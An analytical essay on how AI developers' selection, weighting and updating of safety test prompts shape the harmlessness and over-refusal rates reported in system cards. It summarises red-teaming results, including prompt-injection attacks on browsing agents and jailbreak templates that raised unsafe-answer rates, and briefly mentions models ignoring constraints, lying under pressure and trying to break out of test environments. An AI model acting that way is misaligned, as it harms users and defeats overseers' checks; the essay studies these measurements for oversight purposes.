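Opus 4.6 would look four times as robust as Opus 4.5 against a persistent attack if the report used only the old attacker, and just as easy to break if it used only the stronger one. Together, the results show that Opus 4.6 resists better than Opus 4.5 until the attacker is both strong and persistent.

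When a developer publishes only the new model's score on the new test, readers cannot compare it with the scores in earlier cards. If the score is lower, the developer can attribute the fall to the new test, and readers cannot easily tell whether the model got worse. If the developer also runs the old models on the new test but drops the old test, readers can compare the models on the new prompts but cannot see whether the new model got worse on the old ones. In April, for example, Anthropic reran Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on its new list of categories but did not give Mythos Preview's score on the February list. Readers had to estimate that score from the harder set and from the failure rates on substances.

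The computation required is a weak excuse for not rerunning an old test set. Running the February baseline of about 6,000 prompts in each of seven languages, with and without extended thinking, takes about 84,000 answers per model. For the same card, Anthropic ran four models on a further 140,000 prompts.

Running an old model on a new test can still be unfair to that model if the developer built the test from its failures. In April, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had saturated its automated test of prompt injection on agents that browse the web. It then had professional attackers look for weaknesses in Opus 4.6, and they got at least one attack past the model in 80.41% of 148 test environments. The same attacks worked on Sonnet 4.6 in 55.41% of the environments and on Mythos Preview in only one (0.68%).

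OR-Bench-Hard has the same selection bias, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that certain models had refused. Anthropic acknowledged that attacks designed for Opus 4.6 may miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview. The attacks' success on Sonnet 4.6 shows that many of them transfer, so much of Mythos Preview's lead is probably real, but 0.68% understates how often a determined attacker would succeed against it.

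### Whether updates flatter the developer

Developers can reply that they have to update their tests, because models score almost the same on saturated ones and new kinds of misuse need new prompts.

They can also point out that updates tend to make their models look worse, and that a company that wanted to inflate its scores would not choose such updates. The table of Claude models has six cases in which Anthropic changed the test between two cards and gave the same model's score in both. The harmless response rate fell in five of them and rose only for Opus 4.1. The over-refusal rate rose in all six, though sometimes only slightly.

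This is a good reply to the charge that updates inflate absolute scores, but it is less relevant to comparisons between models. All six cases concern older models, which are the ones a new model is compared with. Opus 4.6 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 0.35 points when each score comes from the model's own card, but by 1.69 points on the February test, because the updates had lowered Sonnet 4.5's score.

Such a result can occur without any manipulation. A company may find a weakness in its current model, write prompts about it, and train the next model to do better. The improvement is real, but the new test gives extra weight to the problem the company knew about and none to problems that nobody has noticed. Updates do not always favour the newest model, though. The update to the substances category lowered Mythos Preview's score more than Opus 4.6's.

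In the addendum for Opus 4.1, Anthropic recommends relying on relative scores for a different test, an automated audit of the model's behaviour, because the choice of scenarios strongly affects absolute scores. That is sensible advice for most safety tests, but the choice of prompts can change relative scores too, as it did when testing in five new languages put Opus 4.1 ahead of Sonnet 4.5.

A developer could also keep a fixed block of prompts in every version of its test and report the score on that block separately. Some exam boards similarly repeat a few questions from one year to the next to compare the two groups of students. The block would need some prompts that current models still fail, since a block that every model passes could reveal a decline but not an improvement. The developer would also have to keep the block out of its training data, or later models might do better on it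 only because they had seen the prompts.

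## Which benchmarks a report includes and how it averages them

A developer can change its headline number without changing the prompts in any test set, because it also decides which sets to run, which results to publish and how to combine them. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and developers have not agreed on which benchmarks every system card should include.

Publishing only the best results raises the reported average even when each result is accurate. Suppose a model averages 90% across many benchmarks, and its scores on individual benchmarks vary randomly with a standard deviation of four points. A developer that runs ten benchmarks and publishes all of them will report an average of about 90%. If it publishes only the best three, it will report about 94%.

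### Averaging saturated benchmarks with a hard one

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. It gives each model one score, the mean of its results on five benchmarks. Four of them (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest) include harmful requests that a model should refuse. The fifth, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias.

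*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the leaderboard's results for 81 models as of June 2026. It counted an answer as a pass only if both of the language models that had graded it gave it full marks. The average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, where almost every model passed almost every prompt. On HarmBench the average was 0.67.

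HarmBench is therefore the only one of the four that still separates the models, but it supplies just a fifth of the overall score. In the audit, closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and models with downloadable weights averaged 0.507, a gap of about 27 points. If the two groups tied on the other four benchmarks, the gap in the overall score would be:

26.9 / 5 = 5.4 points

Every saturated benchmark that someone adds to the average shrinks the gap further. With nine of them beside HarmBench, it would be 2.7 points.

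Weighting benchmarks equally also gives more weight to each prompt in a smaller benchmark. HELM uses 400 prompts from HarmBench and 100 from SimpleSafetyTests, so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt affects the overall score as much as four HarmBench prompts. A model that fails 40 more HarmBench prompts than its rival can make up the deficit by passing ten more of the short, obviously harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests, provided the rival fails at least ten of them.

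Stewart and colleagues then asked whether even the HarmBench score measures one thing. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. In the version that the researchers mainly used, if each model has a single ability, the probability that it passes a prompt is:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the prompt's difficulty, a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If refusing harmful requests is a single ability, one θ per model should predict which prompts that model passes.

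The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted the method to the rest and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones. The best version with one ability per model had a prediction error of 0.322. A version with three abilities (for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text) had an error of 0.258. Giving each of HarmBench's seven categories of harm its own ability reduced the error only slightly more, to 0.255. Ability on direct requests had a correlation of 0.785 with ability on contextual requests, but only 0.451 with ability on copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful.

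The size of the advantage without the copyright prompts is less certain. Two abilities still predicted better than one, but the errors were close, at 0.278 for two and 0.293 for one. Part of this small gap may come from a poor fit of the one-ability model, because that type of model had done worse on the full set than a version with fewer parameters.

The mix of prompts also affected comparisons between companies. When the researchers matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall HarmBench ability, the two families performed differently on 13 of 398 prompts. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright prompts, the families differed on only one. Matching on overall ability may have created the other differences, but the narrower matching could also have hidden real ones. The sample included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one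 company share training methods, so they are not independent.

### Five suites and 26 small models

If safety benchmarks ranked models in the same order, it would matter little which ones a developer picked. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 26 small open models, with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, on five suites:

| Suite | Prompts per model | What it contains |
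|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | unsafe requests across a broad, fine-grained list of risks |
| AirBench 2024 | 5,694 | requests based on government regulations and company policies |
| BBQ | 1,000 | multiple-choice questions on social bias |
| HarmBench | 400 | harmful requests, some in longer contexts |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | short, obviously unsafe requests |

An average over all the prompts in the four suites other than BBQ would mostly reflect SALAD-Bench, which has 77% of those prompts. An average that counted each suite equally would give a quarter of the weight to SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts.

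Shaik and colleagues found that models' safety rankings varied substantially across AirBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and concluded that a model's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. Google's Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench, AirBench and BBQ, but Meta's Llama 3.2 led on SimpleSafetyTests. Bigger models were not reliably safer, and on AirBench the two smallest versions of GPT-2 did better than the larger ones.

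Much of the instability comes from how graders score answers that are neither safe nor harmful, such as gibberish. On most of these suites, such an answer gets 0.5, while a safe answer gets 1 and a harmful one gets 0. A small model that refuses half the requests and helps with the other half would therefore average 0.5, as would one that produces nonsense every time. The second model's score would rise to 1 if nonsense counted as safe and fall to 0 if it counted as harmful.

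On HarmBench, GPT-4o as grader gave 55% of answers the middle mark. Shaik and colleagues tried several ways of scoring those answers, including leaving them out, on 16 of the models. Depending on the method, a model's rank varied over a range of 7.4 places on average. On SimpleSafetyTests, where only 6% of answers got the middle mark, the average range was 0.75 places.

Shaik and colleagues credit the steadier rankings on SimpleSafetyTests and BBQ partly to shorter, simpler prompts, and they found the middle mark more common on complex prompts. But the six strongest correlations they report all involve the models' replies. Long, dense or oddly worded replies got the middle mark more often, and coherent replies that stayed on the subject of the prompt got it less often. A weak model probably answers a complicated prompt with a muddled reply, which the grader then cannot classify. This would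 explain why scores on the complex suites are fragile, though it doesn't directly explain why one model outranks another.

Shaik and colleagues found far fewer middle marks on AirBench for larger models, so this problem should matter less for the assistants that system cards describe. The saturation in the HELM audit is probably a bigger problem for those assistants.

### DeepSeek's results and CAISI's

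An outside test of the same model is one way to see how much a developer's choices affected its numbers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on its open-weight reasoning model R1, reports the model's safety results on six public benchmarks. DeepSeek took four sets of scores from HELM and ran HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer itself.

DeepSeek's own chat service adds a filter that is not part of R1. The filter checks each conversation for risky keywords and passes any matches to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to retract the answer. DeepSeek reported HarmBench scores with and without this filter. The table's average for the other five benchmarks is recalculated from DeepSeek's figures.

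| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% | 97.8% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 89.3% | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 84.0% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 67.0% | 96.4% | 91.5% |
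| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 35.0% | 96.1% | 85.9% |

DeepSeek concluded that R1's safety was comparable to that of other frontier models, which fits the filtered row. Without the filter, R1 was 48 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HarmBench, but averaging in the other five benchmarks reduced the gap to less than nine points. Among the leaders, Qwen2.5's average beat Claude's by 0.7 points, and three-quarters of that lead came from BBQ, the test of social bias.

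Copyright can explain only part of R1's weak HarmBench result, which DeepSeek attributed to the model's failure to refuse requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench's text prompts, so even if R1 failed every one of them, they would account for only 25 of the 65 points it lost without the filter. It would still have failed more than half of the remaining prompts. The score also depended on what DeepSeek graded, since it rose from 35.0% to 58.0% in a version of the test that hid R1's written reasoning.

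DeepSeek also built its own question set. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, so every kind has the same number of questions. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the 1,120 questions without the filter and 8.5% with it. DeepSeek then combined these questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. R1's rate of unsafe answers rose to 85.9% without the filter and fell to 4.3% with it, mainly because the service rejected 87.3% of the requests.

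In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It reports that a later version of R1 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

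DeepSeek's 4.3% and CAISI's 94% may both be right, and the most likely reason they differ is DeepSeek's filter. NIST's summary does not specify whether CAISI tested R1 with the filter, but removing it in DeepSeek's own test closes about 82 of the 90 points between the two figures. The remaining eight could come from the prompts, the attack, the grader or the version of R1, and the summary does not describe the requests in enough detail to separate these causes.

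The choice of test prompts matters more within DeepSeek's own paper, where adding jailbreaks to the same questions raised the unfiltered model's unsafe rate by 61 points. DeepSeek also published that result in a supplement and advised developers who deploy R1 to add a similar filter.

CAISI had a stake in the results. The White House's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and in the announcement the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But DeepSeek's own unfiltered figure is close enough to CAISI's that the main finding doesn't depend on trusting either of them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic paper, also found that R1 answered a substantial portion of unsafe prompts harmfully, and it reported some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's HarmBench scores also put V3 ahead of R1, by 32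 points without the filter and by less than seven with it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of their external safeguards for these tests, so filters explain less of the difference here than they probably do for DeepSeek.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. For jailbreaks, it used 60 StrongReject questions, chosen to cover areas that OpenAI's policies prohibit, in about 20 variations each. That makes roughly 1,200 prompts, all harmful. The reasoning models from both companies resisted most of the attacks, but the Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

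OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the errors and attributed most of that gap to the automatic grader. It had trouble with answers that redirected a request without bluntly refusing it, and the Claude models gave more of these answers. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away certain tenants without saying so. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and explained the duty to apply them to everybody, but the grader marked the answer as a failure.

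OpenAI's choice of metric probably increased the effect of these errors. The score covers only the worst tenth of the attempts, and any safe answer that the grader wrongly marks as a failure lands in that tenth. Suppose a model fails 24 of 1,200 prompts, and the grader also marks 36 safe answers as failures. Over all the prompts, the errors lower the score from 98% to 95%. Over the worst 120, they lower it from 80% to 50%. Scoring the worst attempts is still useful because real attackers keep whichever attempt works.

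Another of OpenAI's tests was biased in the opposite direction, toward Claude. Human testers had found conversations that got OpenAI's models to break their standing instructions, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI said it expected this because the attacks had targeted its own models.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust, while o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more often willing to cooperate with misuse. Both companies found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weak, but only Anthropic found o4-mini weak, probably because the two companies used different kinds of test. OpenAI disguised individual requests, whereas Anthropic, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, described simulated high-stakes situations that often ran over many turns. A model that is good at spotting disguised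 requests can still give in during a long conversation.

The two companies did not run the same prompts with the same grader, so nobody can say how many points of their disagreement come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI did not dispute the finding and said it broadly matched work already under way to reduce disallowed content. Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all.

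### What developers leave out

Most models are never tested in a joint exercise like that one, and readers have only what the developer publishes. The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) uses requests that show clear intent to commit a crime, translated into several languages including English, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of "thousands of queries". xAI reports that the share Grok 4 answered was 0.00 without jailbreaks and at most 0.01 with them. These figures are rounded, so a rate of 0.00 on 3,000 queries could still mean 14 harmful answers.

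xAI states that Grok 4 is precise and refuses only requests with a clear intent to do harm, but the card gives no refusal rate for benign prompts to support this. The harmful prompts are also the easiest kind, because their intent is explicit. Grok 4 complied 14% of the time on AgentHarm, a public benchmark that tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with software tools.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports on benign prompts, but it gives the results of its automated safety tests only as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, such as +0.10% for text safety. A reader cannot tell whether that is a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the rate, or from 10% to 10.1%, which hardly changes it.

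It can also be unclear whether a change is an improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives a change of −10.4% for "unjustified refusals" compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. That would be good if the figure tracks refusals, but bad if it tracks what Google says the test measures, which is the model's ability to answer borderline prompts while remaining safe. Google colours improvements green and regressions red, so anybody who quotes the number without its colour leaves out whether the model improved.

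Google at least compares each model with its predecessor on the same test. But without a starting level, readers cannot compare Gemini with another company's model or check whether scores on a safety test have any room left to improve.

The most extreme form of selective reporting is to publish no report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

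Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench, but few publish results on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar concerns. According to AI News's summary of the table behind that finding, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks that the survey tracked, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongReject.

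The companies do more testing than these counts show, because Anthropic and OpenAI rely mostly on private test sets, which don't appear in a table of public ones. The filled cells are also less comparable than the counts suggest. OpenAI removed the easy prompts from StrongReject before it tested GPT-5.2, so its score would not have been comparable with another company's score on the original 313 prompts, even if there had been one.

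### Strategy, cost and the lack of a standard

Developers have a motive to choose flattering results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, acknowledges that developers' incentives may lead to selective disclosure and treats this as a general problem with rules that rely on companies to inform the public. It also warns of "safetywashing", in which a company reports metrics that make it look safe without making it much safer.

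But having a motive doesn't show that a company acted on it, and some of the omissions fit this explanation poorly. xAI would have had little reason to hide Grok 4's over-refusal, which was fairly ordinary. The model ranked in the upper half of the 14 that Deniz and colleagues tested on benign prompts. The same card also reports that Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure, even though xAI could have left this bad result out.

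Cost is a weak explanation for missing refusal tests. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest have fewer than a thousand text prompts in total, and developers who can afford to run coding benchmarks on whole software projects can afford to run these too. OpenAI's experience with Claude suggests that someone should also read the answers, which takes longer, but the companies publish many results that cost more.

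Relevance is a better reason to leave out a benchmark. Every recent model passes SimpleSafetyTests, so reporting a score on it would make a developer's model look good but tell readers almost nothing. Leaving out HarmBench is harder to justify on relevance because it still separates models, although a developer could fairly object that a quarter of its weight goes to copyright. The lack of a standard makes both omissions easier. When benchmarks rank models differently on safety, as they did for the 26 small models, a company can defend almost any selection, and its staff may sincerely prefer the benchmarks on which their own model does well.

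None of these explanations accounts for why Google reported the changes between models' scores but not the scores themselves. Google needed each model's score to calculate the changes, so it could easily have printed the scores, which would have been just as relevant. It may have worried that people would mistake a failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts for the failure rate in ordinary use, which is a real risk. It may also have preferred not to make comparison with its competitors easy.

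The evidence that a developer chose its benchmarks strategically would be stronger if it had reported a benchmark for several models and dropped it when a new model did badly, or if internal records showed results that it had not published. The first is hard to establish from system cards because they would leave out the new model's score. OpenAI's plan to retire its standard set of disallowed requests is not evidence of this kind, since its models were scoring almost perfectly on that set when it announced the change.

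## Publishing the composition beside the score

Readers could correct for much of the effect of these choices if developers published the make-up of each test set next to its score. Researchers and regulators have asked for parts of that information, but the law requires very little of it to be public.

### What researchers and regulators ask for

Yu and colleagues ended their review of safety benchmarks with ten recommendations and a checklist for benchmark designers. They want every benchmark to have a limitations section that lists the types of risk it covers, the types it leaves out, and its assumptions about how people will use the model. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed were this explicit about their limits. For example, if the designers of a jailbreak test state that it leaves out manipulation over several messages, a company knows not to treat a good score as evidence of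 protection against that kind of manipulation.

Designers can only list the omissions they know about. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and only two look for unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend more open-ended testing, in which programs and outside contributors keep supplying new prompts. The make-up of a growing test set changes from one run to the next, so disclosing it matters even more.

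Their proposal to weight failure rates by how often real users make each kind of request depends on having a separate rate for every category of harm. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.05% of queries concern self-harm and 0.14% are hateful or toxic. The expected failures are:

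Self-harm: 2.2% × 0.05% ≈ 1 in 91,000 queries

Hate and toxicity: 4.9% × 0.14% ≈ 1 in 15,000 queries

The failure rate is about twice as high for hate and toxicity, but failures should happen about six times as often. The method counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, which is too harsh on models that can answer safely without refusing. Using the harmless response rate would fix that, but readers can use it only if the developer publishes it for each category.

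Yu and colleagues wrote for benchmark designers. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), the paper that gave model cards their name, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues had already asked developers to say which datasets they tested a model on and why, and to break the results down by relevant groups and conditions. Some current model cards omit this breakdown.

Official texts are either voluntary or mostly cover what companies tell regulators. The US standards agency NIST, for example, has published voluntary guidance on choosing and running automated benchmarks for language models and reporting the results.

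The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their evaluation methods, metrics and results, and to give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to describe the tests and tasks in each relevant evaluation, explain how they scored them, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. This material goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. The Code concentrates on the largest risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so tests on fraud or hate speech mostly fall outside it.

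California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is also binding and requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers this law and the EU Code, among others. Neither the EU nor the California law requires a company to publish how many harmful and benign prompts it used, or a rate for each category of harm, so developers that include this information in a card do so voluntarily.

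### What current cards disclose

The next two tables compare five cards' tests of ordinary harmful requests. The first covers the prompts and the second covers the scores.

| Card | Number of prompts | Source of prompts | Languages | Changes since the last card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | About 6,000 baseline, 140,000 harder | Handwritten baseline, generated harder set | Seven, with a rate for each (harder set in English only) | Added Hindi and a category on explosives |
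| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Not given for single requests | Not given for single requests | Seven, with one combined rate | New test of influence operations, otherwise "routine evaluation updates" |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Not given | Conversations that resemble real use | "Multiple", not named | Added a harder set and reported both |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not given | Not given | Not named | Compares each model with its predecessor |
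| xAI, Grok 4 | "Thousands" | Not given | Several, including English, Chinese and Arabic | Not given |

| Card | Over-refusal rate | Categories | Rate for each category | Category weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Yes | 15 (14 in the harder set) | For a few, such as child safety | Equal in the harder set, not given for the baseline |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Yes | 16 | For a few, such as child safety | Not given |
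| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Not with these results | Named | Yes | Not given |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only as a change from the previous model | Not given | No | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 | No | Requests with clear criminal intent | No | Not given |

The Opus 4.6 card came closest to a full account of its test prompts. For the harder set, it gave the number of harmful and benign prompts in each policy area, so readers know exactly the ratio of harmful to benign prompts and the weight of each area. The Fable 5.1 card, published seven months later, gave no count for its single-request tests and referred readers to the Opus 5 card for most of the method.

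The margins of error allow a rough estimate of the missing count. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, the number of independent answers behind a rate p with a margin m is about:

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

On the API, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% with a margin of error of 0.73 points, which implies about 3,600 answers. In the same table, it scored 99.53% on claude.ai with a margin of 0.08 points, which implies about 28,000. Anthropic may have collected fewer answers through the API. Or, since the test runs in seven languages, it may have counted the translations of a prompt as one observation for the API score and as seven for the claude.ai score. Readers can't tell which from the published figures, but they could if the table included the number of answers.

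Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI published a rate for each category. The GPT-5 card, for example, shows a decline on threatening hate speech that an average could have hidden. But OpenAI gave no over-refusal rate with those results, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement in other categories came from extra caution. OpenAI has since said more about how it chooses its prompts, explaining in the GPT-5.6 card that it built its test set around cases in which its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses".

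According to the GPT-5.6 explanation, the set is harder than ordinary traffic, and comparisons with the older models probably favour the new one because OpenAI chose prompts that the older models had handled badly. The explanation doesn't give the size of either effect. To work that out, readers would need to know how many of the prompts came from each model's failures.

Anthropic could add category rates with almost no extra work. It must already have calculated them, because it reports that illegal substances account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Recording changes to the test set would also take little work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, already has a change log for the document. OpenAI could add a second log of the prompts and categories it has added or removed since the previous card.

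Some of the clearest disclosure is in material for general readers. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that its 600 election requests include 300 harmful and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all the harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or one in 300. The count also helps readers avoid making too much of the perfect score, because a model that fails 1% of such requests would still pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time.

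### Anthropic's warning about its behavioural audit

Anthropic also gives a more general warning about composition in the Fable 5.1 card's section on its automated behavioural audit. In the audit, one AI model probes the model under test in simulated situations, and a judge model scores what happens. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios.

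The judge scores almost every session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including some that are unlikely to come up. A conversation about personal finance, for example, gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute scores for some behaviours "reflect the distribution of seed scenarios" and that scores are "valuable primarily for comparing models".

Suppose a behaviour can only occur in 40 of 4,100 sessions, and a model scores 5 out of 10 on it in each of those sessions and 0 in the rest. Its average is about 0.05, which looks negligible. If Anthropic replaced 40 of the other sessions with 40 more of this kind, the average would double to about 0.1 without any change in the model. A second model that scored 2.5 in the same sessions would have half the first one's average in both versions of the audit, so the change in mix here affects the absolute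 scores but not the ratio between them.

The warning helps because it tells readers not to interpret a low number as a low rate of bad behaviour in use. Anthropic repeats it in plainer words on the Transparency Hub, where people who never open the card can see it. But the tests of harmful requests have no such warning, although their rates depend on the mix of prompts in the same way. Those rates are percentages, so readers are even more likely to take them as the chance that something goes wrong.

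Anthropic does not say how many of the 2,100 scenarios concern fraud or weapons, or how many could trigger each behaviour, so nobody outside the company can convert the averages into rates. It does list seven blind spots, much as Yu and colleagues recommend. One is that most of the sessions are in English, so the audit gives too little weight to misbehaviour that happens more readily in other languages. Anthropic does not give the exact share of English sessions, which could be 55% or 99%.

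Comparisons between models are also less reliable than the warning implies. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. It cooperated with misuse a little more readily but was less likely to ignore explicit constraints. An audit with more misuse scenarios would probably widen the gap, and one with more constraint scenarios might close it. For this card, Anthropic also added scenarios about models trying to break out of their test environments, which was a sensible response to recent incidents but changed the mix of scenarios again.

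### A minimum disclosure

A developer does not need to publish any prompts to let readers check most of these effects. Suppose a company reports that its new assistant, Model Z, has a harmless response rate of 96.9% and an over-refusal rate of 3.9%, and adds this table:

| Category | Harmful prompts | Harmless responses | Benign prompts | Refusals of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 396 (99%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
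| Hate speech | 300 | 294 (98%) | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| Self-harm | 150 | 144 (96%) | 150 | 12 (8%) |
| Illegal drugs | 100 | 85 (85%) | 150 | 3 (2%) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 50 | 50 (100%) | 0 | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 969 (96.9%) | 700 | 27 (3.9%) |

Below the table, the company adds a few notes:

- The headline rates count every prompt equally.
- Staff wrote all the prompts, in English.
- Two reviewers labelled each prompt, and the company left out 40 prompts on which they disagreed.
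- Model Z and the three models before it all responded harmlessly to the same 820 harmful prompts.
- The drugs category is new. The previous model scored 92% on it and 98.0% on the other four categories combined.

A reader might first notice the zero in the weapons row. Model Z has a perfect score on weapons prompts, but without benign prompts the company can't rule out that the model refuses every question about chemistry. The overall over-refusal rate of 3.9% doesn't cover the subject. Fifty prompts is also a small sample, since a model that fails 6% of such requests would pass all fifty about one time in twenty.

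The same gap is visible in the counts from a real test. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, given control of a computer, refused 82.6% of 112 harmful tasks, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. The summary mentions no permitted tasks. For coding requests, Anthropic paired the forbidden requests with an equal number of permitted ones, so a reader can see that Haiku 5.5 got better at telling the two kinds apart. The computer-use figures don't show whether it made the same improvement there.

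Readers can also recompute Model Z's score with their own weights. If every category counts equally, the harmless response rate is 95.6%. A charity that wants to use the assistant on a helpline might care only about self-harm and drugs, in equal parts:

(96% + 85%) / 2 = 90.5%

That is more than six points below the headline, and the charity can work it out without asking the company for anything.

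Readers can also use the notes to interpret the score. If all 40 disputed prompts were harmful and Model Z had helped with every one, its harmless response rate would be 969 out of 1,040, or 93.2%, so leaving them out cannot have raised the score by more than 3.7 points. All four models passed 820 of the 1,000 prompts, so most of the set does not distinguish between them. Model Z failed 31 of the other 180, or 17%. Its overall score is lower than the 98.0% in the previous card, but the drop comes from the new category, since it scores 98.2% on the other four.

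Even with the table, readers wouldn't know whether the 15 failures on drugs were recipes or overly detailed safety advice, or whether the grader was strict or lenient. A few randomly chosen prompts and answers, which the EU Code calls for, would help. Random selection matters because a company that picks its own examples can pick flattering ones.

Even one chosen example can be informative, though. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic printed a harmful prompt before and after rewriting it to hide the intent. The original openly asked for a plan to recruit vulnerable teenagers leaving foster care and move them into sex work. The rewrite left out the sex work but still asked how to find young people without family support, manage their relocation and control their communication. Most people would still find that alarming. If the other rewritten prompts were similar, it isn't surprising that the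 models' harmless response rates hardly changed on the harder set.

### Objections to disclosure

The most common argument for keeping tests private is that published prompts end up in training data, so later models may do well on them without handling similar prompts any better. This is a strong reason not to publish a whole test set, but a report can still give the number of prompts in a category and the failure rate, because knowing that a test has 400 prompts about fraud doesn't help a model pass it.

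Publishing prompts can also help people misuse a model, particularly prompts on which the model failed. A prompt that got a model to explain how to make a weapon is an attack that anyone could copy. Category rates reveal much less, but an attacker can still use them to see where the model is weakest. If a category's failure rate is high, the attacker could discover that with a few attempts anyway. For example, if a model fails 15% of drug requests, someone who tries ten different ones has about an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the rate is very low, knowing it does not help the attacker find the rare prompt that works.

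A developer might still reasonably withhold the rate for biological weapons, or give only an upper limit. If it does, it should say so and state whether the category counts towards the total.

Publishing the composition of the test prompts would add little to system cards, although they are already long. With 16 policy areas, a table like Model Z's would have 64 figures for the counts and results and would fit on one page. Readers tend to skip long tables, whether of prompts or rates, but one journalist or researcher who recalculates a score can tell everyone else. Companies also find room for subjects they consider important. The table of contents of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card shows about three pages on tests of challenging prompts and about 28 on monitorability, which is how easily people can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning.

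A stronger objection is that a developer can tune the mix and then disclose it. Model Z's developer could have filled the fraud category with 400 crude requests that any model would refuse, and the table would look the same. Readers can reweight the categories, but they can't correct for the choice of prompts within one or add a category that the developer left out.

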